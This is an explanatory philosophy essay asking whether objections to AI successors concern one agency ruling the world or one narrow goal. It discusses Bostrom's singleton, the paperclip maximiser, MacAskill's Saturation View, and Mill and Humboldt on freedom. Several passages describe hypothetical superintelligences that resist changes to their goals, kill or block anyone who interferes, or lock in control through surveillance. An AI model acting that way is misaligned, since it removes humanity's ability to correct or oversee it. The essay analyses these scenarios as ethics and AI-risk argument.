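# Unified control and unified value: what the plurality objection to AI successors targets

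## What it means for a world to have one ruler or one goal

An AI successor is an AI system, or a population of AI systems, that takes over from humanity the shaping of the long-term future. People care about many things, such as family, knowledge, play, justice, worship and beauty, and they disagree about how much each matters. According to the plurality objection, an AI successor is unacceptable because it would replace these many values with one goal. The objection applies even if the successor pursues that goal with perfect competence.

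The usual illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. He imagined that a well-meaning team of programmers had made a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, where anything people used to care about survives only if it helps to make paperclips.

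Most people will agree that this outcome is terrible, but it is harder to say which feature makes it so, because the example combines one ruler with one goal. The machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and nobody can stop it. Bostrom gave separate reasons for the two features. He used the paperclip goal to show that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. He expected the first superintelligence to have no rivals because it would plan better than anybody else and could develop technologies that nobody else had. He thought it could quite possibly bring about almost any outcome it chose and kill, persuade or block anyone who tried to interfere.

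Either feature can exist without the other. If a paperclip-maker had many equally powerful neighbours, they could refuse to sell it their iron. An unrivalled superintelligence could want something other than paperclips. Bostrom recommended giving it philanthropic values, so that all humans and probably many other sentient creatures would get a significant share of its beneficence, and he warned against building one that served only its creators. These machines would be as powerful as an unrivalled paperclip-maker but would produce very different worlds.

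So people may object to the paperclip future for different reasons. Some dislike its sameness. Others would object to any single agency deciding for everybody, however broad its sympathies. Still others fear that a world with one set of aims would have nobody left to notice a moral mistake. *Optimization and its Discontents*, a Cosmos Institute essay about formulas for the best future, emphasizes who decides. It argues that the variety that matters is a by-product of free people developing in their own directions. On this view, the same variety supplied by a planner would presumably not be enough.

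### Bostrom's singleton

The established term for a world with one ruler is "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

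Whether something counts as a singleton depends on what else is within its reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were so far apart that none could affect another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within its reach.

Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. A friendly superintelligent machine could also be one, provided that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So could a moral code. If a code tells its followers to favour one another, and enough agents accept it and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, holdouts may do better by joining, and the code could spread to everyone. The result is a singleton if the code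 is prescriptive enough to make world society act in a coordinated, goal-directed way. A singleton need not be a society, however. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, mentions one that might obliterate civilisation upon coming to power.

Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain a wide variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. Even if the singleton is a superintelligent machine, it might only guarantee security or carry out a few other minimal tasks of government, so discreetly that its inhabitants would hardly notice it from day to day. It might also increase the diversity within its domain if that helped it achieve its goals.

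This remark breaks the link that the paperclip example suggests between having one ruler and having one goal. We can't infer what a agency wants, or how many ways of life it leaves room for, from the fact that it rules a world alone. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* goes much further and considers a global dictatorship with a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. It argues that, under the right circumstances, the dictator would work out what is truly valuable, become motivated to pursue it, and mostly succeed. That is a great deal to assume, and whether a single agency can protect many values needs a separate argument. But the assumption concerns what the dictator wants, and the dictator has the same control whether or not it is true.

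One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is problematic because nobody in it has to take orders from anybody else. He says a singleton could form through convergent evolution, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. He counts the shared values, together with all the individuals and cultures that hold them, as an "agency" in a broad sense, and therefore as a singleton.

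He uses the word broadly because, on his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, which are costly even for parties that never go to war. Parties who all want the same outcome have much less reason to race, so they may solve such problems without a ruler. The entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is just as broad, and requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

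The broad sense of "singleton" covers both a world with one ruler and a world with one goal, which is harmless when studying coordination but misleading when assessing the plurality objection. A hundred independent civilisations, each well able to defend itself, would form a singleton in Bostrom's sense if they had all come to care only about paperclips, even though none governed the others. A world republic whose citizens agree on almost nothing except its constitution is also a singleton. The claim that a singleton would destroy the plurality of values is true of the hundred civilisations and false of the republic because only the civilisations have come to share a single goal, regardless of who is in charge.

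The narrower idea is unified control, which a world has when one agency has the final say over how it is run, whatever that agency values. The republic has unified control because its institutions have the last word, even though millions of people vote. The dictatorship and the unrivalled machine also have it, but the hundred civilisations do not. Nor does a world in which everyone enforces a moral code on everyone else, unless some court or council has the authority to settle what the code requires. The opposite of unified control is a multipolar world, which has several independent powers, none able to overrule all the others.

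### Three meanings of "one goal"

"Goal" is as ambiguous as "singleton". People who say an agent has one goal may mean that it can place all outcomes in a single ranking, that it counts only one thing as good in itself, or that it would fill the world with one kind of thing. The paperclip machine fits all three descriptions, so it is a poor example for telling them apart.

A single ranking is by far the least demanding kind of unity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, decision theorists treat preference as a relation between options. An agent's preferences between pairs of options generate its preference ordering. If the ordering is consistent (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and so on), a utility function can usually represent it by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

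An observer cannot infer what the agent cares about from the existence of these numbers alone. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, notes that expected utility theory by itself does not require chocolate ice cream to have more utility than vanilla. By the same reasoning, the theory does not require an agent to prefer a large heap of one good to a mixture of several. An agent's behaviour can also fit a utility function without the agent representing one in its mind.

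Value monism is the theory that only one thing is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contrasts it with pluralism, the theory that there are several values that do not reduce to each other or to some "supervalue". The most familiar monists are hedonistic utilitarians, who hold that pleasure is the one ultimate good and that friendship and knowledge matter only so far as they contribute to it.

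Counting the goods a theory recognizes can be hard. A theory on which well-being is the only value is monist in name only if "well-being" is shorthand for several things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. Similarly, when designers describe an AI successor as having the one goal of human flourishing, "human flourishing" may cover a long list of goods.

A world filled with one kind of thing is an outcome, which Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) calls a monoculture. The paper argues that most standard theories of welfare recommend one. On those theories, how good a world is depends only on the welfare levels of the beings in it. If resources are fixed and digital minds can be copied, the best policy is then to find the life that yields the most value per unit of resource and produce it repeatedly. Some people call this "tiling the universe with hedonium". The identical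 lives might be blissful, so the charge of monoculture applies to more than worthless things like paperclips.

A small example shows how far apart the three meanings lie. Suppose that a planner has twelve units of resources to divide among friendship, knowledge and music, and regards each of the three as good in itself. The planner scores a division by taking the square root of the amount spent on each good and adding the results:

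score = √friendship + √knowledge + √music

The square roots give each good diminishing returns, so quadrupling the units spent on it only doubles what it adds to the score. If the planner spends all twelve units on music, the score is √12, or about 3.5. An even split of four units each gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, the highest possible score. Every possible division gets a score, so the planner has a single ranking, and it maximises that score as relentlessly as any paperclip machine. Yet the planner recognises three ultimate goods and builds a world containing all three.

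A pluralist list of values doesn't guarantee a varied world, because the outcome also depends on the formula that combines them. Suppose the goods stay the same, but each unit of music now adds 1.1 to the score and each unit of friendship or knowledge adds 1, with no diminishing returns. The even split scores 12.4 and a world of nothing but music scores 13.2, so this planner fills the world with music. It still regards friendship and knowledge as good in themselves, but a unit of either always adds less to the score than a unit of music.

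Nor does monism guarantee a uniform one. Go back to the square roots, and suppose that they measure how much pleasure friendship, knowledge and music produce, and that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. The numbers are the same as before and so is the best division, four units each, although the theory behind them is now monist. A hedonist who gets tired of doughnuts has a reason to move on to something else. (The reason may not last. A planner able to design new minds could build ones that never tire of doughnuts, and this is roughly how Forethought's digital copies get in.)

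Forethought offers a more ambitious formula of the same general kind. In it, an experience adds less to the value of a world the more very similar experiences that world contains, and each region in the space of possible experiences can contribute only a limited amount. The value of the world is the total over all regions for positive experiences, minus the corresponding total for negative ones. The formula still gives each world a single number that depends only on facts about beings that have welfare, but it ranks a world of many different good experiences above a world with the same total welfare in near-duplicates. Whether variety among good lives deserves this weight is open to dispute, but such a ranking counts as "one goal" as long as somebody can write it down.

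The planner's formula adds scores for friendship and music, but this need not make them forms of a single good. Some readers will object that adding the scores requires a common measure, and that whatever it measures is the one true good. This objection assumes that nobody can rationally weigh two considerations without a common consideration in terms of which to compare them. Bernard Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called that assumption "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". People weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without supposing that both are examples of a third thing.

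Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit allows precise comparisons between them, and two items are incomparable if no relation such as "better than" or "as good as" holds between them. The lack of a common unit does not entail that comparison is impossible. James Griffin also denies that pluralism entails incomparability, and he points out that an informed person may want a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another. That preference still ranks the two things, but it is hard to see it as a measurement of amounts of the same thing.

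Some pluralists disagree. They accept that certain values cannot be ranked against each other, and Elizabeth Anderson holds that choosing well among goods generally means giving each its due, which does not require a common scale. Someone who agrees with her has reason to object even to the even-handed planner, who has used a formula to settle some questions that a formula may not be able to answer. This objection is legitimate but much milder than the objection to paperclips, because friendship, knowledge and music all survive under the planner.

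In its starkest form, the plurality objection targets unified value, which is narrower than a single ranking. A world has unified value when all effective power serves the same narrow final goal and everything else counts only as a means to it. A final goal is narrow if one kind of thing satisfies it, such as paperclips or copies of one experience.

Unified value can be hard to see from outside. The essay *In Praise of Boredom* describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser that uses quite complicated policies to pursue a goal with "a single term compactly defined". Such a machine might keep mines, laboratories, telescopes and fleets of ships, each only for as long as it helped to make paperclips. For thousands of years, a visitor could mistake the machine's territory for a rich civilisation.

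### The four cases

Since control and value can vary separately, they combine in four ways. An AI successor could bring about any of them.

| | One narrow goal | Many values |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | An unrivalled superintelligence turns the Earth and then nearby space into paperclip factories. | A single superintelligence keeps the peace and enforces a few basic rules, while billions of people and AI systems live by aims of their own. |
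| **Many powers** | A hundred independent AI civilisations, none able to overrule the rest, each turn their own territory into paperclips. | A hundred independent AI civilisations with different arts, laws and loyalties share the galaxy, and none can overrule the rest. |

The paperclip example occupies only the top left cell, which combines one ruler with one goal, so it cannot show which of the two makes that world so bad. The two worlds with only one of these faults are better tests. The peacekeeping superintelligence should trouble anyone who objects to one agency deciding for all, even if life under it is highly varied. Someone who objects to a narrow goal should find the hundred paperclip civilisations about as bad as the single machine, even though they are independent of one another.

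Powers can have the same kind of goal without sharing a goal. The hundred paperclip civilisations share one and have no quarrel, because a paperclip made by any of them counts equally for all. But if each power wanted only to expand its own territory, their goals would conflict. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, competing colonisers would race through space and burn up the "cosmic commons", the resources that all of them could otherwise have used. These colonisers are not a singleton even in Bostrom's broad sense, since they fail to solve their coordination problem. Still, if they care only about expansion, their world may have as little room for music or friendship as the world of paperclips.

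Real worlds would seldom fit neatly in one cell, because control and value both come in degrees. An agency might be able to defeat every challenger yet leave taxation and territory to others, so that it has only one of Bostrom's two powers. It might have final authority over weapons but none over family law. Control can also vary in how long it lasts. Bostrom thinks that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. That would be lock-in, a state in which changing the institutions or values is impossible or very difficult. A world republic whose citizens can vote to dissolve it has unified control but no lock-in.

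Unified value comes in degrees in at least two ways. First, goals can be more or less narrow. Copies of one experience are a narrower goal than pleasure of every sort, which is narrower than a list that also counts knowledge and friendship as good for their own sake. Second, the share of power behind a narrow goal can vary. A successor might devote 99 per cent of the galaxy to paperclips and leave one per cent to people and their descendants, who would then have at least a billion stars. Bostrom observed that if a superintelligence could bestow vast enough benefits, even a tiny share would guarantee somebody a very long and very good life. A galaxy divided this way would not strictly have unified value, even though it would be almost all paperclips. Anyone who rejects the all-paperclip future has to decide how much of their objection still applies when people keep one per cent.

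## The view that the objection is to a uniform future

On one reading, the plurality objection is only about what the future contains. A universe of paperclips would be bad because it contains nothing else, and it would be just as bad if a hundred independent powers had built it. A single ruler would be worrying only to the extent that it made a uniform future more likely.

### Why a capable AI might build a dull world

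Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in 2011 that most goals an AI could have would lead to sterile, boring futures, because the AI, though competent, would not share human intuitions about the importance of novelty and diversity. That year, in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, he recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a basis for further reflection.

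Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He did not object to a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share, and thought the future would look like this if things went right. But he thought a varied galaxy would appear only if something wanted one and worked to create it, and that this wish was an accident of human evolution that most possible minds would lack.

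His main example is a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this kind of near miss to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not connect you to somebody 90 per cent similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky argues that even if any intelligent agent has to explore, this gives it only a limited reason to seek novelty, because exploration (trying options to find out how good they are) trades off against exploitation (using the best one found so far). Suppose an agent will eat ten thousand dinners, can choose among a hundred dishes, and cares only about taste. If a few tries are enough to judge a dish, the agent spends several hundred dinners sampling and then eats its favourite more than nine thousand times. Most people would keep switching dishes even if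 they knew which one was best.

A commenter in a discussion of the longer version of the 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, disagreed, and thought it made little sense to expect a phase of exploring followed by a phase of tedious exploiting. Learning how to expand through a galaxy, for instance, would take such large experiments that the exploring would last a very long time. That may be right, but the tedious phase would still come later. The machine would study stars only to learn how to use them, and would stop when further study no longer helped, though nobody knows whether that would take a century or a billion years.

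Boredom is also more selective than a dislike of repetition. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that people don't want to get bored with breathing, but that playing one level of a video game forever is still repetition even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. So an AI with a crude rule against repeating itself could satisfy it by changing only the colours.

### The proof that favours copies

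If Yudkowsky's replayed experience is blissful, and every mind in the universe enjoys it, it is no longer obvious that anything has gone wrong. Most standard theories of welfare imply that such a monoculture is the best possible use of resources. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a short proof of this implication in Forethought's paper on the Saturation View, a theory he has been developing with Christian Tarsney.

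The proof compares two worlds with equally vast populations. In Variety, everybody has a very good life, and the lives differ enormously in character, but the best are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everybody is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life.

The argument relies on two principles, Pareto and Anonymity. According to Pareto, if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second and somebody is better off, then the first world is better. According to Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Both sound harmless, since under Pareto it is good to make people better off, and under Anonymity we can't favour anyone because of who they are.

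For a small version, let Variety contain a gardener with welfare 8, a mathematician with welfare 9 and a singer with welfare 10.

1. Raise the gardener and the mathematician to 10, and change nothing else about them. Call the result Variety*. It is better than Variety, by Pareto.
2. Compare Variety* with Homogeneity, which contains three copies of the singer. Each world has three people at 10, so the two are equally good, by Anonymity.
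3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The argument works for any account of welfare, not just the view that welfare is pleasure, as long as the value of a world depends only on how well off its inhabitants are. In the past this result had little practical importance, because institutions that tried to enforce uniformity tended to make people worse off. With digital minds that can be copied, uniformity might no longer have that effect.

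MacAskill gives up both principles in their general form and keeps versions that apply only when the two worlds contain the same kinds of lives. The first step of the proof still holds, because the gardener is still a gardener at 10. The second step fails, because Variety* and Homogeneity contain different kinds of lives. He compares this to believing that the natural environment has value in itself, which already implies that a change can be slightly better for everyone and still make the world worse.

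### Whether variety matters in itself

The proof shows only what someone who prefers Variety must give up. To argue that the preference is worth that sacrifice, MacAskill starts with an intuition. He imagines a moment of love or creative insight more wonderful than anything people have experienced so far. Some other moment would be very slightly better and take the same resources to produce, so the universe consists of near-endless repetitions of that other moment, and the first never happens. MacAskill feels that this would be a tremendous loss. He connects the feeling to an old idea, which Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz discussed, that a perfectly good God would create many forms of worthwhile life and not just the best one.

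Some readers felt no such loss and thought Homogeneity was the best possible future. MacAskill conceded that his view probably wouldn't move them much, but he asked whether, given an extremely long life, they would rather fill it with many different wonderful experiences or repeat the single best one over and over. He expected that many people would choose the varied life even if boredom were not a problem.

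He moves from one life to many with an argument that C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare used to support utilitarianism. According to this argument, you judge an outcome impartially by imagining that you will live through every life in it. If you would want variety among your own experiences, you should then want variety among everybody's. This step is open to doubt, because someone who lives a varied life can remember and compare its parts, but nobody lives through a whole universe.

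Elliott Thornley made the related objection that turning Homogeneity into Variety requires making some particular person's life worse without making anyone's life better. MacAskill replied that the same complaint would rule out any value beyond welfare, including the value of art, knowledge or the natural environment. He added that choosing a varied life also makes some moments of it worse than they could have been, and we don't think those moments give the person a reason to regret the choice. The reply about art shows that the objection applies equally to other values many people accept, but it won't persuade somebody who thinks a painting nobody will ever see is worth nothing.

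MacAskill also argues from things that seem to have special value because they are the first of their kind. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole for the thousandth time is less of an achievement than reaching it first. But these examples may not apply to experiences. We admire the first expedition partly for its daring, but few people would think that the second couple to fall in love had a less valuable love than the first. MacAskill can accept this, because on his preferred version copies lose little value until there are enormous numbers of them.

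Another worry is that variety is good only for its effects. MacAskill grants that it helps people explore and learn, and is a sensible hedge against being wrong about what has value. He still finds Homogeneity worse after allowing for both. A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought this intuition came from imagining life in Homogeneity. If everyone is a copy of one person, either they are radically deceived about their whole lives, or they never meet anyone different from themselves and have no interesting company. In the second case they would probably be much less happy than people in Variety. On this account, a diverse world is better because its people have better lives.

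This objection is strong because it is hard to imagine Homogeneity while keeping everyone's welfare as high as the example requires. The singer may owe much of her happiness to friends who are nothing like her. A commenter on MacAskill's replies argued that if good relationships are part of welfare and require people who differ, a planner would have to fill the universe with copies of whole communities rather than copies of one person. The commenter did not find an endless series of improved Earths obviously worse than a more varied universe. Anyone who agrees but still recoils from Homogeneity is probably objecting more to the copies' loneliness than to the fact that they are copies.

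### How much a copy is worth

Under the Saturation View, near-copies count for less and less. Its formula uses a map of types of lives or experiences, with similar types close together. Each life adds its welfare to a total at its own place on the map and may add some at nearby places. MacAskill calls this total the intensity, I. A saturation function, φ, converts the intensity at each place into value, and the value of a world is the sum of these values across the map.

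The function has to start at zero and rise as intensity rises. It must also be concave, so that returns diminish, and it approaches a limit of 1 without exceeding it. One function that fits is

φ(I) = 1 − e^(−I)

Take ten lives with welfare 1 each, and suppose that there are ten types of equal importance, so far apart that no life adds anything to another type. If each life is of a different type, every type has intensity 1:

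10 × (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 6.32

If all ten lives are of the same type, that type has intensity 10 and the other nine have none:

1 − e^(−10) ≈ 1.00

Total welfare is 10 in both worlds, but the varied one scores more than six times as much. Making the copies happier would not close the gap, because no type can contribute more than 1. Even if each copy had welfare 100, their world would score about 1.00.

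As it stands, this curve is much too harsh on small numbers. The first life of a type adds 0.63 and an identical second life adds only 0.23. MacAskill thinks that two blissful clones are a lot better than one, and he prefers a curve that stays almost straight until near-copies become very numerous. We can get this effect by raising the limit for each type from 1 to 1,000 and stretching the curve to match:

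φ(I) = 1,000 × (1 − e^(−I/1,000))

Now the ten varied lives score about 10.00 and the ten copies about 9.95. If the copies were one per cent happier, they would score higher, at about 10.05. The original contrast returns with ten thousand lives, which score about 6,321 if they are spread evenly over the ten types but about 1,000 if they are all copies of one type. So somebody can accept the Saturation View and still care almost entirely about total welfare in a village or on a planet. Uniformity becomes a serious fault only on a very large scale, but an AI successor might operate on that scale.

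The Saturation View's map also deals with trivial differences, like the recoloured pixels in Yudkowsky's video game. A life that differs from another only in the shade of some background object is next to it on the map, so it loses value at nearly the same rate as an exact copy. MacAskill considered using a different view as a foundation, on which two exactly identical experiences count as only one. On that view, a second copy of a blissful life adds nothing, but a copy with a different shade on a background object adds as much as the original. The best future would then be a huge number of almost identical lives, which is not what people who dislike monoculture want.

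Whether a future counts as uniform depends on how we draw the map. MacAskill leaves open whether the map could rest on an independent notion of similarity, but for now he suggests treating it as a mathematical device that captures our judgements about which variety is worth having. Two people can therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about whether a given future is uniform, since a musician, for example, might see a galaxy with a million kinds of mathematician as a monoculture.

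The limit on each type also appeals to philosophers because it helps avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding up welfare implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of wonderful lives. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by assuming that barely good lives, however many there are, can reach only part of the map's value. He counts avoiding it as a further reason to believe that variety matters. This reason is rather weak, because the formula avoids the conclusion only with that extra assumption, which he defends partly by appealing to how repugnant the conclusion is.

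### Varied suffering

If variety makes good lives better, it may also make suffering worse. MacAskill compares Diverse Hell, where each person suffers a distinct form of torture, with Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. If we treat suffering as the mirror image of happiness and use the first curve, ten tortured lives with welfare −1 each score about −6.32 if they are all different and −1.00 if they are identical.

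Many people will find this wrong, since the tenth victim suffers as much as the first whether or not the torments match. MacAskill admits that his intuitions are mixed and that he feels only weakly that Diverse Hell is worse. He points out that supporters of the Saturation View needn't accept this ranking. They could recognise many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience, so that varied and identical tortures would count the same.

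That reply leaves a deeper problem, which he calls "cheap suffering". On the first curve, once a world contains ten identical torments, an eleventh subtracts only about 0.00003, while a barely good life of a new type, with welfare of 0.001, adds about 0.001. Adding both would therefore make the world better. Putting all suffering into one type doesn't help, because different torments would then count toward the same limit.

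The obvious repair is to let suffering add up without limit while keeping a limit on good things. The worst possible futures could then be far worse than the best ones are good. MacAskill objects that we would have to devote ourselves fanatically to preventing the worst outcomes, however improbable. He would rather set the limit on badness astronomically high, so that further suffering adds little badness only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies. The problem remains in principle, and he regards it as the strongest argument against his view.

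People who object to a uniform future can avoid much of this trouble by limiting their claim to good things. They can want a wide range of joys without having to think that a wider range of agonies is worse. But then uniformity is not a fault in itself and matters only when it leaves out something good.

### Who passes the test

The formula has no term for who is in charge. The ten varied lives would score 6.32 even if a sole ruler created them all, and ten lives of the same type would score 1.00 even if ten independent powers each created one. On this reading, a superintelligence that nobody can challenge is acceptable if it fills its domain with varied good lives, but a free federation of civilisations is unacceptable if its members all make the same thing.

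Independent powers could also differ from one another while each is uniform internally. If each of ten powers filled its territory with copies of a different type of good life, together they would score close to 10, the highest possible total on the first curve. Conversely, individual choices that each make sense on their own can produce a monoculture that nobody intended. MacAskill imagines many beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible and who all settle on the same best life. If these beings value variety, they might all prefer an arrangement under which different groups live differently. Variety would then resemble a public good such as clean air, which everybody wants but nobody has enough reason to provide alone.

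We can also apply the formula to the galaxy that is 99 per cent paperclips and leaves one per cent to people. Suppose that the whole galaxy could support 1,000 units of welfare, spread evenly over our ten types. On the first curve it would score almost exactly 10. One per cent of it would support 10 units and score 6.32, so people would keep 63 per cent of the possible value. On the stretched curve, they would keep just over one per cent. The share they keep depends on how close a galaxy's resources could bring us to the limit. MacAskill suspects that getting close would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, in which case leaving people only a small reserve might lose a great deal of value.

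MacAskill says that a future full of diverse and joyful lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human-inspired or of human origin. Such a future would leave out alien and AI forms of life. So even an opponent of AI successors who objects only to uniformity has a reason to want AI minds in the future, provided that they have good lives and don't crowd out everyone else's.

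### A thousand pointless goals

Suppose an AI successor has a thousand final goals, each as pointless as making paperclips, such as making granite spheres, staples, or heaps of gravel with a prime number of stones. It gives each goal a thousandth of the galaxy. Or suppose a thousand independent AIs have one of these goals each. Both futures have many goals, and the second also has many powers, but neither seems better than the paperclip universe. If none of the machines can feel anything, nobody in either future has any welfare, so every type has intensity zero and the score is zero, the same as for paperclips alone.

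The number of goals therefore cannot be what matters. A larger number may improve the odds that some goal is worthwhile, but the value would then come from that goal, and the other 999 would add only competition for resources.

This case also exposes a weakness in the paperclip example. People who dislike the paperclip universe mostly object because there is nothing good in it, though they may think they are objecting to its sameness. A thousand kinds of junk would not satisfy them either. *Value is Fragile* allows for this, since Yudkowsky thought that a future could lose its worth in several ways. He imagined a mind that only feels as if it were making discoveries, and a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. The machine's future could be full of novelty and still be worthless.

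A fair test of the objection to uniformity requires a world that is good in every way except for its repetitiveness. A world of endless copies of one blissful life comes closest, and reasonable people disagree about that world. The objection still has some force there, but much less than the horror of the paperclip universe suggests.

### Different experiences and different values

The plurality objection, as people usually put it, is that one goal would replace many values. A map of experiences may not capture this loss, because minds with very different experiences could all hold the same view of how the world should go. For example, a sole ruler might design billions of minds, some of which delight in music and others in geometry or in senses that no human has, while all are convinced that the ruler's plan for the universe is the best.

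By default, MacAskill applies the formula to experiences, which he sorts by features such as their emotional quality, their complexity and what they represent. On this version, a conviction matters only insofar as it changes what somebody experiences. Two neighbours may spend similar days gardening and listening to music but disagree about God, property and what their grandchildren should be free to do. Their disagreement might barely affect where their experiences fall on the map, although it would matter a lot if either of them had to decide how to run the world.

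He has a good reason not to apply the formula to whole lives. Doing so would favour helping people with very unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off. On the first curve, an extra unit of welfare for the only life of its type, with welfare 1, adds 0.23, while the same unit for one of ten identical lives adds about 0.00003. Applying the formula to experiences avoids much of this unfairness, but it leaves out even more of what makes people's values their own.

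Yudkowsky lists "learning, discovering, freely choosing" among the things he would want in a future civilisation. A ruler could give minds the experience of choosing freely even if it had designed them to choose as it wished. The Cosmos Institute objects that a map of experiences omits people working out for themselves what is worth caring about.

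## The view that the objection is to one agent deciding for all

Perhaps this omission is what troubles people about an AI successor. If so, their objection is about control. They value plurality because it comes from people independently working out their own lives, and they would not want a ruler to supply the same variety. They can still call a universe of paperclips bad, but they would also reject a universe full of music, friendship and mathematics if one agent had decided who got which.

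### The case against planning variety

The Cosmos Institute, which funds and teaches technologists working on AI, replied to MacAskill in a 2026 essay. It agrees with him that varied lives are better than copies, but thinks he has misunderstood why. In its view, variety is "the condition under which value itself comes into being". People who live among others unlike themselves and try different kinds of work develop further than people who don't.

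They also learn things that nobody could have told them beforehand. Artisans, traders and families each know something about their own corner of the world, and institutions such as prices, the common law and science let these scraps of knowledge interact without anybody having to collect them. A planner who tries to collect them will fail, according to the Institute, because this kind of knowledge can't be written down and exists only in the doing. (Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning in much the same way, and one of the essay's headings is the title of his Nobel lecture.)

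The Institute adds an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. Nobody can know in advance what people will discover, so a theorist who ranks possible futures has to guess what people will come to value. The Institute accuses MacAskill of historicism, Popper's name for the belief that a powerful enough method can predict the course of human affairs. That charge fits Marxism, Popper's usual target, better than it fits MacAskill, who ranks futures but doesn't predict which one will happen. But Popper's point about new knowledge still applies to MacAskill, because a ranking made today leaves out futures that nobody has thought of yet.

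One reader asked whether the Cosmos Institute was against all top-down theorising, and doubted that not thinking would work better. A reply on the Institute's page cited Thomas Malthus, who got his predictions wrong because he couldn't anticipate what people would discover or value. The essay is milder, and accepts that some futures are much better than others and that comparing them is fine. It objects to the authority claimed for the answer. It argues that people settle what is worth wanting by arguing about it, and that a position earns its authority by surviving objections. According to the Institute, MacAskill replaces this process with the settled intuitions of one philosopher and his collaborators, and presents the result as the answer.

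This complaint seems unfair to MacAskill, who published his formula along with the objection he finds hardest to answer, and then replied to critics. It would be fair against a ruler who put the formula into effect when nobody could object, and an AI successor could be in that position.

### Humboldt and Mill on a life of one's own

The Institute draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill. Humboldt wrote *The Sphere and Duties of Government* in 1791 and 1792, as a young man. According to the *Editor's Introduction* to the Cambridge edition, Joseph Coulthard's English translation appeared in 1854, around the time Mill began to think of writing an essay on liberty. Mill took the essay's epigraph from that translation.

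Humboldt held that the true end of a human being is to develop all their powers into a harmonious whole. This requires freedom, and also "a variety of situations", because uniform surroundings hold back even the freest person. The Institute calls variety a by-product of freedom, which is only half of Humboldt's view. He thought that freedom and variety together produce individuality, and that individuality produces more of both.

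Humboldt also thought variety helps because nobody can develop every human talent in one life, so people share in each other's talents by living together. For this to work, they have to differ enough to admire something in each other, but not so much that they can't understand it. MacAskill's formula has no such condition, so it gives the same score to a million types of life whether they share a planet or live in separate galaxies and never meet. Humboldt would presumably have seen little use in variety among people who never meet.

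Humboldt also noticed a kind of oppression that works by shaping people's circumstances rather than restricting the people themselves. A planner who chose everybody's neighbours, teachers and opportunities would oppress them in this way, even without giving an order. In another passage, reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he claims that the happiness for which man is destined is "no other than that which his own energies procure for him". If that is right, a planner can't give people happiness and can at most leave them enough room, and enough difficulty, to get it for themselves.

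In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued for "different experiments of living" and gave several reasons for letting people choose their own way of life. These reasons are not all equally strong objections to a superintelligence choosing for everyone. One is that people differ. Mill observed that a coat fits a man only if it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he thought a life was harder to fit than a coat. But a planner that knew each person well enough could design a life to suit each of them. Mill also compared judgement and moral feeling to muscles, which grow stronger only with use, so someone who merely follows custom gets no practice in choosing. A planner could allow for this too, by leaving people plenty of hard choices.

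Mill's third reason, which differs in kind from the others, is that a person with a tolerable amount of common sense and experience does best to live in his own way simply because it is his own, whether or not another way would be better in itself. This claim doesn't depend on people choosing well, so a planner can't overcome it by knowing more. Mill accepts that somebody might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using his own judgement, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He also imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange men and women for them, even though the work would still get done.

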